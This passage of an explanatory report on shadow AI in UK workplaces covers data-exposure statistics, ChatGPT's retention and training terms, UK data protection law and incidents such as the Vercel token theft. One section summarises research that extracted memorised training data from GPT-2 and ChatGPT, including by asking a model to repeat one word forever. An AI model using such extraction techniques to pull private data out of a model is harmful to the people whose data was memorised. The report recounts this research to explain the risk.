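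Cyberhaven reports that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools involved sensitive data. It counts copying and pasting as well as prompts, and it treats data as sensitive if the customer's own rules mark it that way. It excluded customers who mark everything as sensitive, but a company that marks nearly everything would still be included, and its rules might give a routine sales email the same label as a list of passwords. The figure is useful as a measure of how often staff use AI with data their employer has labelled, but it is a poor guide to how often they share something that could do harm.

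Netskope counts violations of its customers' data policies, and found an average of 223 a month per organisation, twice as many as a year earlier. About 3% of AI users were responsible. In the top quarter of organisations the average was 2,100, from 13% of users. Netskope considers the totals an underestimate because half of organisations have no enforceable data policy for AI apps. That seems right, since software can only detect violations of policies that have been set up in it. Typical prompt volumes grew sixfold in the same year, so violations per prompt probably fell.

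Harmonic's published rates have fallen too. Sensitive data appeared in 8.5% of prompts in a study that SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in January 2025, in 6.7% of 176,000 prompts in the first quarter of 2025 (Zawya), and in 4.4% of a million prompts in the second quarter (Harmonic Security, *GenAI Data Exposure*, 2025). The fall doesn't necessarily mean that staff have become more careful, because the full-year rate of 2.6% includes more than six million prompts to translation and design tools, which hardly ever contained anything sensitive. The shares that SecurityBrief reports from the same dataset work out at about 4.2% for ChatGPT alone, only slightly below the overall rate in the second quarter.

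Files are riskier than typed prompts. Sensitive data appeared in 22% of uploaded files in the second quarter of 2025 and 26% in the third, according to Harmonic Security's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data*. SC Media reported that files accounted for about 80% of credit card exposures and 75% of customer profile leaks in the second-quarter data. The sales manager's list of 400 customers is the kind of data people upload as a file.

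The companies also disagree about which data is most common:

- Harmonic Security found that business and legal content made up 38% of the sensitive data it detected, code 30%, and strategic financial data such as forecasts 17%. Passwords and access keys were only 1%, though a single working key can let a stranger into a system.
- Netskope put source code first, at 42% of violations, followed by regulated data (personal, financial or health records) at 32% and intellectual property at 16%.
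- LayerX found personal data in 5.8% of all conversations, and financial data and IT or security data in just under 1% each.

LayerX's category of personal data includes names, email addresses and phone numbers, so an employee's request for ChatGPT to improve their own CV would presumably count. Because so many of the conversations were on personal accounts, some of this "exposure" may be people sharing their own details. LayerX found sensitive data more often on ChatGPT (8.4% of conversations) than on Microsoft 365 Copilot (3.7%). It suggests that the business product operates in a more controlled environment, but private use of ChatGPT could also explain part of the difference.

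Detection software also misses some sensitive data. Akamai explains that traditional data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for exact matches, known patterns and listed words, which works for a card number but not for a screenshot, or for a business plan that someone describes piece by piece over a long conversation. Detection also does not always mean that data left the company. In the study SiliconANGLE reported, employers were mostly able to block the request or warn the user.

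Harmonic Security attributes 16.9% of the year's sensitive data exposures to free personal accounts, and SecurityBrief reports that most exposure was through tools the business provided. The share from personal accounts could be higher, because Harmonic identifies the type of account for only five providers and describes its customers as "security-conscious". Still, on this evidence, ending shadow AI would stop only a minority of a company's sensitive prompts, and the rest would go to providers it had a contract with.

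### Comparison with the surveys

The records and the surveys are fairly consistent on how AI users get their tools. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's survey, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Netskope's series began with figures not far from these, at 78% on personal accounts and 25% on managed ones. The gap is larger for employer tools, perhaps because some workers counted tools that their company provides without a managed login.

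Most estimates of how many people use AI at all also agree fairly well. Cyberhaven recorded 38% of employees using AI web apps in June 2026, and LayerX recorded 30% using AI in a month and 48% over a longer period. YouGov put current use among British workers at 32%. Netskope's figure was well below these, at 15%.

Microsoft's survey is harder to reconcile with these records, especially its finding that 51% used unapproved tools every week. LayerX found that only 18% of workers used *any* AI tool weekly. If both figures held for the same workforce, at least 33% of employees would be using AI for work every week entirely on phones, home computers or other places that LayerX does not monitor. Some employees certainly do this, but 33% seems high, and differences between the two samples probably account for some of the gap.

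Surveys again show much higher rates of sensitive-data sharing than network records do. In a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe, 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. Netskope detected such sharing by 3% of AI users in a month. Part of the difference is the time period, since 3% a month could add up to about a third of users in a year if they were different people each month, though some are probably the same. The rest could come from AI use on phones, employers with no data policy to violate, and employees who consider information sensitive when the software would allow it.

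## What providers' terms and UK law say about the data

When staff put company data into a personal chatbot account, the provider's consumer terms largely determine what happens to it. The NCSC warns that a provider "may" keep or reuse the data unless privacy controls are in place. For ChatGPT, that wording is, if anything, too weak. By default, OpenAI stores what people type and allows itself to train models on it, and it still stores the text when users choose settings that prevent training.

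Storing data, training a model on it and exposing it to strangers are easy to confuse. A provider can store a customer list for years without training on it, or train on it without any stranger seeing it. A stranger can also read a stored list that was never used for training.

### One customer list, step by step

Suppose the sales manager pastes the list of 400 customers into ChatGPT on a free personal account. The browser encrypts the list on its way to OpenAI, so someone on the same wifi can't read it, but OpenAI needs readable text to produce an answer. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers personal accounts in the UK, the company collects prompts, uploaded files and details such as the user's IP address and device, and processes them on servers outside the UK, including in the United States.

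OpenAI then keeps the conversation, including the pasted list, until the manager deletes it. Archiving the chat doesn't change this, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. A deleted chat disappears from view at once, and OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, except for data it needs for security or legal reasons and content it has already "de-identified" and separated from the account.

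Deleting the chat may also leave copies elsewhere in the account:

- If ChatGPT saved an uploaded file separately, the manager has to delete that copy too, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Files in a project stay until someone deletes the file or the project.
- If ChatGPT fetched the list from a connected app, disconnecting the app stops future access but leaves the data in any chat that used it.
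- ChatGPT can keep "memories", which are details it carries from one chat into later ones, and these have their own delete control. It could bring up a customer's late payments months afterwards, though only to someone using the manager's account.

OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to see users' content when they are investigating abuse or a security incident, helping a user or fixing a fault, handling legal matters, or improving its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. OpenAI logs this access and asks users not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used". Billions of messages pass through consumer accounts each day, so the chance that anyone reads a particular one is presumably tiny.

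According to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, so an employee who pays for a subscription gets no more privacy on this point. If the user switches training off, OpenAI will not train on new conversations, but that commitment doesn't cover a list pasted the week before.

Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer in it, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A manager who is pleased with the sorted list and clicks thumbs up may therefore have allowed OpenAI to train on all 400 customers' data.

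De-identification may not help the customers much either. OpenAI describes it as changing personal data so that it no longer identifies "you", which in a privacy policy addressed to users means the account holder. OpenAI does not explain in the policy what it does with other people's names in a pasted document.

OpenAI also shows advertising to some users of its free and cheapest plans. It can choose adverts based on the current chat and, if the user consents, past chats. It says it does not share conversations with advertisers.

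OpenAI's policy allows it to disclose data to public authorities and others where the law requires it, and in some cases where OpenAI decides that a user has broken its terms. If another company buys OpenAI, the data can go to the buyer. If the manager signed up with a work email address, OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists, for example so that the employer can add it to a business account. Once the manager joins a business account, its administrators may be able to read what is in it.

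The most private option for an ordinary user is a temporary chat, which is not saved to history or memory, or used for training. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, or longer for legal or safety reasons.

The NCSC's "unless" fits training well but storage poorly. ITPro's "strong chance" is closer to OpenAI's terms. An employer cannot check how an employee has set up a personal account.

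### Consumer and business accounts compared

By default, OpenAI does not train its models on content from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its developer API. Qualifying organisations can decide how long OpenAI keeps their data, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have made similar commitments to business customers about training.

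With a business account, the list still goes to OpenAI, which stores it. The employer gains a contract with OpenAI and, usually, an administrator who can get into the account after the employee has left.

| Account | Trains on chats by default | Keeps chats for | Human review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes (Free, Plus and Pro) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes, for limited purposes | OpenAI |
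| ChatGPT, business | No | A period the employer sets, if it qualifies | Depends on the contract | OpenAI |
| Claude, personal | Yes, since September 2025 | 30 days, or five years with training on | Limited | Intelligibberish |
| Gemini, personal | Yes | 18 months, adjustable | Yes, with a limit of three years | Intelligibberish |
| Copilot, personal | Varies by plan | Varies | Unclear | Intelligibberish |
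| Claude, Gemini and Copilot, business | No | Depends on the contract | No for Copilot | Providers' commitments on training; Intelligibberish on review |

The rows for personal Claude, Gemini and Copilot accounts come from Intelligibberish's *AI Privacy Audit February 2026* (2026), a guide on a small website, and only roughly indicate the terms in late 2026. The guide is unreliable on ChatGPT. It lists only the Free and Go plans as using chats for training by default, although OpenAI also includes Plus and Pro. It also gives the retention period as 30 days, but that is how long OpenAI takes to remove a chat after the user deletes it. The 30 days given for Claude is probably the same mistake.

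The Claude row also shows how quickly terms can change. Anthropic did not generally train on consumer chats until 2025. That August, it announced that it would start and asked users to choose, with the switch set to "on" by default. An employee who had picked Claude for its privacy could have lost that advantage by clicking "accept" on a pop-up. The change did not apply to employers with business contracts.

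### What the NCSC said in 2023

The agency had addressed much of this on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. In *ChatGPT and large language models*, David C and Paul J wrote that a model does not automatically learn from people's questions, despite the common fear that a chatbot will repeat one person's question to somebody else. The developer trains the model before people query it, so typing a secret into the chatbot does not add it to the model.

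They were more worried about the company running the model. They wrote that it can see the queries, stores them, and will "almost certainly" use them to develop the service at some point. Its staff or contractors might read them, and a later version of the model might incorporate them. They also pointed out that a question can be sensitive because of who asks it, as when a chief executive asks how best to lay someone off. Many harmless questions from one login can also be revealing when combined.

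They advised against putting anything sensitive into public chatbots, or asking anything that would cause trouble if it became public. They preferred "private" models for sensitive material, either from a cloud provider or on the organisation's own machines. But they also wanted organisations to let people experiment safely, so the tone of the September 2026 post was not new.

A chatbot still does not rewrite its model after each message, and OpenAI describes further training on people's conversations as a separate step. A chatbot's memory feature saves notes to one user's account, where no other user can see them. These notes can now make the chatbot appear to have learned something overnight, although saving them does not change the model.

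The controls have changed more. In March 2023, ChatGPT users had no simple way to turn off training on their chats, and OpenAI did not yet sell a business version. OpenAI added a switch the following month and launched ChatGPT Enterprise that August. This probably explains why the NCSC wrote "almost certainly" in 2023 but "may" and "unless" in 2026. Accounts also hold far more than they did, so a stranger who got into one today could find saved files and data from connected apps as well as old questions.

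### The order to keep deleted chats

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting data as promised. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence, such as ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

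The order applied to free and paid personal accounts and to ChatGPT Team, the small-business version at the time. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, or to developers whose contracts already meant that OpenAI kept none of their data. If a manager with a covered account had deleted a customer list that June, it would have disappeared from the screen, but OpenAI would have kept a copy.

OpenAI opposed the order and told users that it changed nothing about training, but it still had to preserve the chats of people who had opted out of training. This did not break OpenAI's terms, which had always allowed it to keep deleted chats when the law required.

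OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025, though it kept the chats it had already preserved. In January 2026 a district judge upheld a further order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. The lawyers could not publish them, but the order still gave outsiders access to conversations whose authors had no part in the case. A British employer whose data was in the sample would have had little chance to object.

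### Shared chats in search engines

A ChatGPT user can send a colleague a link to a conversation, and anyone who has the link can read it. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI offered a tick box that let search engines find a shared chat. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through Google, some of them very personal. OpenAI withdrew the option almost immediately and worked with search engines to remove the results.

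Users had to tick the box before OpenAI published their chats, but many plainly did not expect the chats to appear in Google. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had less warning. That August, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, because pressing the share button created a public web page.

Neither case involved a hacker or a model repeating its training data. David C and Paul J had already warned in 2023 that stored queries might be hacked, leaked, or "more likely accidentally made publicly accessible". The sales manager is probably more likely to expose the sorted list by sending a colleague a link to it than through model training.

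### Can a model repeat what it was trained on?

A language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data word for word, because it learns by adjusting billions of numbers to get better at predicting the next piece of text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text, then picked out passages that were unusually easy for the model to predict. They checked 1,800 of these and confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim copies of training data, including some people's names and contact details.

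Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, did the same to ChatGPT. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to produce other text, some of which came straight from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. OpenAI then blocked the method.

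The researchers could not choose what text these attacks extracted, so the attacks do not show that a competitor could get a firm's customer list by asking ChatGPT for it. Related work by Carlini and others found that larger models memorise more, and that models are much more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in the training data. A list that one manager pasted once is therefore unlikely to be reproduced, while a standard contract that half the sales team pastes every week is more likely to be.

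However, researchers could confirm that these passages were memorised because the originals were on the public web for comparison. Outsiders have no copy of the private chats that OpenAI trains on, so if a model produced a line from somebody's customer list, they would struggle to tell whether it was real or invented. The lack of known cases is therefore only partly reassuring. The risk still seems low for any single document, and well below the risk that someone breaks into the account where the document is stored.

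### Data protection law

The customers' names and contact details are personal data, so the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) applies. It places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions. The employer is the controller of the customer list and remains responsible even though the manager used a personal login.

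The manager's motive could matter. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a personal grudge. An employee who pastes a list into a chatbot to prepare for a meeting is doing the employer's work, which makes it much harder for the employer to disclaim responsibility. A manager who took the list to use in a new job would probably become a data controller in their own right.

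An employer that uses a processor must have a written contract that, among other things, limits the processor to the employer's instructions. OpenAI offers such terms to business customers. With a personal account, OpenAI's only agreement is with the manager, and its privacy policy names OpenAI as controller. This is arguably worse for the employer than a missing processor contract, which is how lawyers often describe the problem, because the employer has given its customers' data to another company that will use it partly for its own purposes. The employer needs a lawful basis for sharing the data and should have told the customers.

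Mondaq gives a more serious example from human resources, where a manager uses an unapproved chatbot to draft a disciplinary letter or a table for choosing whom to make redundant. Some of what the manager enters may be health information, for which the law sets stricter conditions. The article treats this as a breach of the requirements for lawfulness, fairness and transparency. That is probably right if the manager pastes in a named person's file, but a manager who asks for a template and adds the name afterwards has shared no personal data.

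Overseas transfer is a further difficulty. For a user who lives in the UK, the controller is OpenAI's American company in San Francisco. UK law allows transfers to a country or scheme that the government has approved, or under standard contract clauses, and OpenAI says it relies on both. But those arrangements cover transfers that OpenAI makes. If the law treats the employer as the one sending the list to California, the employer needs its own legal route, and it cannot have signed standard clauses for an account it doesn't know about.

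A controller must report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A breach includes a security failure that leads to unauthorised disclosure. The manager had permission to use the list but not to give it to OpenAI, so pasting it probably counts as a breach. The Dutch data protection authority, which applies nearly identical rules, took that view of chatbot use in 2024.

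An employer does not have to report every such breach. If the list contained business email addresses and the manager deleted the chat the same day, the employer could reasonably decide that the risk to the customers was negligible and only record the breach, which it must do in any case. That decision would be harder to justify for patients' records.

The 72-hour reporting period starts when the employer becomes aware of an incident, which gives companies a reason not to look for shadow AI. A company that never looks will seldom have to report anything, though it may be in breach of its separate duty to keep data secure. A company that follows the NCSC's advice and encourages staff to admit using unapproved tools will hear about more incidents, and the 72 hours include weekends. The NCSC's advice is still the better course, but a company that follows it should decide beforehand who will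 assess the incidents.

The ICO has said since 2023 that data protection law applies to generative AI as it does to any other technology. In April 2023 it published eight questions for organisations developing or using such systems, including what their lawful basis is and whether they are a controller or a processor. In June 2023 Stephen Almond, one of its executives, said the ICO would check whether businesses had dealt with the privacy risks before introducing the technology. An employer cannot have done that for a tool it does not know about. The maximum fine for the most serious infringements is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though one pasted list would not lead to a fine close to that.

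### Confidentiality, trade secrets and privilege

Much of what companies want to protect is not personal data. Contracts protect information such as product designs and bid prices, and so does the law of confidence, under which someone who receives information in confidence must not misuse it. If the sales manager's company has promised a client that it will not show the client's plans to any third party, pasting them into a chatbot on a personal account probably breaks that promise, even if nobody at OpenAI looks at them. The law firm CMS says more broadly that employers face legal and reputational trouble when staff use tools before the organisation has had a chance to put governance in place.

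Regulations from 2018 define a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps by its holder to keep it secret. One employee's chat is unlikely to end the secrecy, because information on OpenAI's servers is not generally known in the trade. But a careless employer may fail the requirement to take reasonable steps. If a company sues a former employee for taking its pricing formula, and the defence shows that half the office had been pasting the formula into personal accounts for two years and nobody minded, the company will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable steps to keep the formula secret.

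Legal professional privilege lets a client withhold communications with a lawyer from courts and opponents, provided those communications are confidential. In *Munir*, a 2026 decision about lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist, the Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber stated that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, which breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. It gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of a closed tool that avoids the problem.

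The tribunal's remark misdescribes the technology. ChatGPT is not open-source, and uploading a document to it does not publish the document. The tribunal also sorted the tools by brand, although Copilot has a consumer version and ChatGPT has business ones. Its legal conclusion is open to argument. English courts have long accepted that a client can show someone a privileged document for a limited purpose without losing privilege against everyone else. Other courts need not follow the remark, because the tribunal was considering lawyers' conduct and did not have to decide whether a particular document was privileged.

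A solicitor would still be unwise to test it with a client's papers. In February 2026 an American judge reached a similar result with better reasoning, ruling that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them to others. An English court could read OpenAI's terms in the same way.

### The proposals on AI agents

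None of this law was written with AI agents in mind, but the government has begun to add rules for them. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government added further plans to a factsheet in November. LBC reported that organisations covered by the rules could have to monitor what their agents do, notify others affected by an incident and preserve evidence of what went wrong.

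These duties are proposals that still need consultation and parliamentary approval, so no employer has to comply with them yet. The UK government's *Futureproofing* (2025), an earlier factsheet on the bill, describes a similar procedure for changing the rules by regulation once the bill becomes law. Ministers would have to consult, and Parliament would have to approve the regulations. Ministers could not use these powers to create criminal offences.

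The bill was still before Parliament in late November, when MPs debated it after the House of Lords had added a clause on AI agents. The clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Jack Miller objects in *Cyber security* that a company can't lose oversight it never had. He also reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company, HelmGuard, monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial reason to want stricter rules. But his objection applies to shadow AI. If the sales manager connects an unapproved agent to the work mailbox and it starts deleting messages, the employer never had oversight of that agent.

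Most employers would be outside these rules anyway. The bill amends 2018 regulations on essential services such as energy, transport and health, along with some digital services, and would add data centres and larger IT service providers. Ministers could add other sectors only if those sectors are essential to the economy or daily life. A hospital trust might one day have a legal duty to monitor its agents, including any that staff set up without asking, but an ordinary company would still be bound only by data protection rules and its own contracts.

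## Reported incidents and breach statistics

In the best-known cases of staff giving confidential data to ChatGPT, the data reached a provider that should not have had it, but there is no public evidence that anyone misused it. The clearest case of harm is a break-in at the American company Vercel, which came to light in April 2026. An employee had connected an outside AI tool to a work account, and an attacker got in through the connection. None of the organisations in these cases is British.

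### Data given to ChatGPT

In spring 2023, according to the Korean press, three employees in Samsung's semiconductor business put confidential material into ChatGPT within about three weeks. One pasted in source code to find a bug, another wanted to improve code for spotting faulty equipment, and a third asked for minutes of a recorded meeting. Samsung banned generative AI tools internally that May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner: 40% of Firms to Be Hit By Shadow AI Security Incidents* still cites the case as a warning.

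The Samsung case is weaker evidence about shadow AI than it looks, because the semiconductor business had just allowed its staff to use ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that a competitor obtained the material, though OpenAI may have trained a later model on it.

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. The spreadsheet covered applicants to a programme that buys back, rebuilds or raises homes in a region that flooded badly in 2022. It had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. It included names, addresses, dates of birth, health information and some comments on people's finances, but no bank details or passport numbers. The first estimate was that the upload exposed up to 3,000 people, according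 to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. Forensic analysts later put the number at 2,031.

GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025) noted that the agency told the public in early October, nearly seven months after the upload. The agency's statement does not explain how it learned of the upload, so much of that time may have passed before anyone noticed.

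The NSW Reconstruction Authority says there is no evidence that the data is online or that a third party has accessed it, and it considers the risk of misuse low. The state's cyber security agency is checking the internet and the dark web for the data. These checks could find data that was published or put up for sale, but not data that was quietly used for fraud. The risk does seem low, though, because a stranger would have needed access to the worker's ChatGPT account or OpenAI's systems, and there is no evidence that anyone got it.

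The agency still had to pay for a forensic investigation, contact everyone in the programme, offer support to those affected and commission an independent review. It has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools. It has also limited manual downloads from its core systems, which would make a similar leak harder whatever tool the worker used.

In the American case, Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. CISA is responsible for defending civilian government networks. Politico reported the uploads in January 2026 in *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version*. None of the documents was classified, but some were marked "for official use only", meaning the government considers them sensitive and does not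 intend them for release.

TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the uploads set off internal security alerts, even though the user was CISA's acting head. It also reports that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed whether the uploads had exposed government information.

This may not have been shadow AI, because Gottumukkala had asked CISA's information office for special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for its other employees at the time. According to CISA's statement, printed in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* (2026), he last used it in mid-July 2025 under an "authorised temporary exception". The exception may not have covered uploading those files. Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask what it covered,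 which documents Gottumukkala had uploaded and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them.

Only the New South Wales upload was clearly shadow AI, since Samsung and CISA had both allowed the people involved to use ChatGPT. The three cases also can't show how common such leaks are. Two happened at public bodies, which have to answer to politicians and the press. A private company that found a similar upload might decide the risk was too small to report, and nobody outside would hear of it.

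### The Vercel break-in

At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies, used a work Google account to sign up for Context.ai's AI Office Suite. The employee granted the product "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update*. Vercel itself was not a customer. It is unclear whether Vercel had a rule against the tool, but the NCSC's definition of shadow AI does not require such a rule.

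When someone connects an app to a Google account, Google gives the app an OAuth token, a string of characters that the app uses instead of the user's password when it requests data. A thief who steals the token gets whatever access the owner granted to the app, usually without needing a password or a code from the owner's phone.

An attacker broke into Context.ai and stole tokens belonging to some of its consumer users. Context.ai noticed an intruder in its Amazon cloud systems in March 2026 and blocked them, but the theft emerged only later, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026). The attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, then the company's internal systems. There the attacker listed and decrypted what Vercel's bulletin (2026) called "non-sensitive environment variables".

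Developers often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. Vercel lets customers give a variable a stricter "sensitive" setting, so the decrypted "non-sensitive" variables could have included working keys whose owners had never changed the setting. The attacker also reached employee information and internal logs, according to Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026), though Vercel said that the most sensitive secrets were not included.

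This was harm and not only exposure, because an attacker deliberately used the access to take data. How much anyone lost is less clear. The Hacker News reported that someone using the name of a known hacking group claimed responsibility and was asking $2 million for the data, but the security company Trend Micro (2026) lists the sale as unverified. Its timeline also includes one customer's report on X that OpenAI warned them on 10 April about a leaked access key. Vercel published its bulletin on 19 April, so if the key did come from Vercel, at least one customer heard about the problem from OpenAI first. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October.

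The case closely fits the NCSC's warning that an attacker who takes over an AI tool gains the tool's privileges. But an attacker could have stolen tokens from a calendar app in much the same way, so the case is not good evidence of a weakness peculiar to AI. AI adds to the problem mainly because assistants tend to request wide access, since they need to read a user's mailbox, for example, to be much help with email.

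The employee may not have typed anything confidential into the tool, in which case software that scans prompts for sensitive text would have found nothing. Controls on the Google accounts would have been more useful. Context.ai says Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions. Context.ai has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is a good one, because an employer administers its Google accounts and can require approval for every app that connects to them.

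Attackers could also have stolen tokens from an approved tool, but Vercel could then have cut off the connection as soon as it heard about the break-in.

### How IBM estimates the cost of a breach

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* tried to measure how often shadow AI is involved in breaches and what it costs, which a handful of cases cannot show. The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, did the fieldwork, and IBM sponsored the study, analysed the results and published the report. IBM sells the kind of security products that the findings favour.

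The study covered 600 organisations in 16 countries and regions, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. About 8% of them, or roughly 48, were in the UK. Researchers held 3,470 interviews with people who knew about the breaches, from chief executives to IT staff. For each type of cost, the interviewees marked a point on a number line instead of giving an exact figure, which IBM says protected confidentiality and encouraged more organisations to take part. The average total was $4.44 million, made up of four parts:

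- Detection and escalation, such as forensic work and crisis management, cost $1.47 million.
- Lost business, including downtime and customers who left, cost $1.38 million.
- The response afterwards, including legal costs, fines and help for victims, cost $1.20 million.
- Notifying regulators and the people affected cost $0.39 million.

These figures are estimates, not sums from the accounts. Lost business, nearly a third of the total, is the least certain part because it includes an extrapolated value for customers who left or never came. IBM acknowledges that it did not draw the sample at random, so no margin of error applies. It also did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did, and it believes its sample leaned towards those with more mature security programmes.

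The researchers excluded very small and very large breaches, and the ones they kept ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records. If each person counted as one record, the New South Wales breach and the sales manager's list of 400 customers would both have been too small to include. The study therefore provides little evidence of what a typical pasted list costs an employer.

### The 20% and the $670,000

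In the 2025 study, 20% of organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI, 69% said they had not had one, and 11% were unsure. The study included only organisations that had been breached, so these percentages can't be generalised to all companies.

It is also unclear whether shadow AI caused a fifth of the breaches. IBM says in its summary that 20% "suffered a breach due to security incidents involving shadow AI", but the question shown beside the result was only whether the organisation had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. An organisation could truthfully answer yes if criminals had stolen its records through a phishing email and it had also caught someone pasting contracts into a chatbot. Only 44% of the organisations with a shadow AI incident said it had led to data compromise, which would be odd if every such incident had caused a data breach.

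The $670,000 figure is the difference in average breach costs between organisations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and those with a low level or none ($4.07 million), whether or not shadow AI played any part in the breach. Breaches that did involve shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, about $200,000 above the overall average.

IBM has sometimes confused these figures. In *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), an article promoting the study, IBM said that a high level of shadow AI "added" $670,000 to the global average breach cost. That would put the average for organisations with a high level of shadow AI at $5.11 million, but it was $4.74 million, only $300,000 above the global average.

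It is also unclear how organisations knew which group they belonged in. The averages imply that a little over half had a "high level" of shadow AI. Yet only 37% had any AI governance policy, and only 34% of those regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, or about one organisation in eight overall. Most of the others were presumably going by impression. An expensive breach may also have led an organisation to search its systems for months and find more shadow AI, in which case the cost of the breach would explain the high reported level.

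Even with perfect measurement, the two groups could differ in ways unrelated to AI. Breaches cost an average of $10.22 million in the United States and about $3.7 million elsewhere. If 16% of the organisations with a lot of shadow AI were American, compared with 5% of the others, their average breach cost would be about $700,000 higher even if shadow AI had no effect. IBM does not publish the make-up of the two groups, so readers cannot check for such a difference. Differences in size, industry and overall security could also affect the comparison.

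IBM compared 30 factors in this way, each in isolation. Organisations with complex security systems had costs $740,000 higher than those with simple ones, but many of them may also have had a lot of shadow AI, so the amounts cannot be added together. The rankings also depend on the method of analysis. IBM said that shadow AI had replaced the security skills shortage as one of the three costliest factors, based on an analysis that put shadow AI at about $200,000 and the skills shortage at about $173,000. When IBM compared high and low levels of each factor, the difference in costs for the skills shortage was $1.57 million, more than twice the difference for shadow AI.

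Shadow AI may still be harmful, and a breach plausibly costs more when the security team did not know where the data was. IBM attributes the extra cost to slower detection and containment, but breaches involving shadow AI took 247 days to find and contain, against 241 for all breaches, a small difference. Security teams also found 57% of the shadow AI incidents themselves, compared with 50% of breaches overall. That is a higher share than one would expect for something hidden, although the data excludes incidents that nobody found.

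### The 2026 edition

The next edition covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The share with a shadow AI incident more than doubled, according to ComplexDiscovery's detailed account of the study, *Policy without control* (2026). The UK figures come from IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026).

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
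|---|---|---|
| Reported a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost of UK breaches | £3.29 million | £3.13 million |

Some of the rise from 20% to 43% is probably real, because far more people were using AI at work by 2026. But IBM studies different organisations each year, so the figures do not show that any particular company's position got worse. The term "shadow AI" had also become much more familiar, and people may have applied it to incidents they would have called something else a year earlier.

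The extra cost of breaches involving shadow AI also looks larger in 2026. The average for all breaches includes these cases, so a comparison with that average understates the gap. If the 43% of breaches that involved shadow AI averaged $5.39 million, the other 57% must have averaged about $4.69 million, a difference of about $700,000. The same calculation for 2025 gives about $240,000. The 2026 gap is close to IBM's $670,000 figure, but that figure compares high and low levels of shadow AI, and ComplexDiscovery gives no new version of it. The objections about cause also apply to the 2026 gap.

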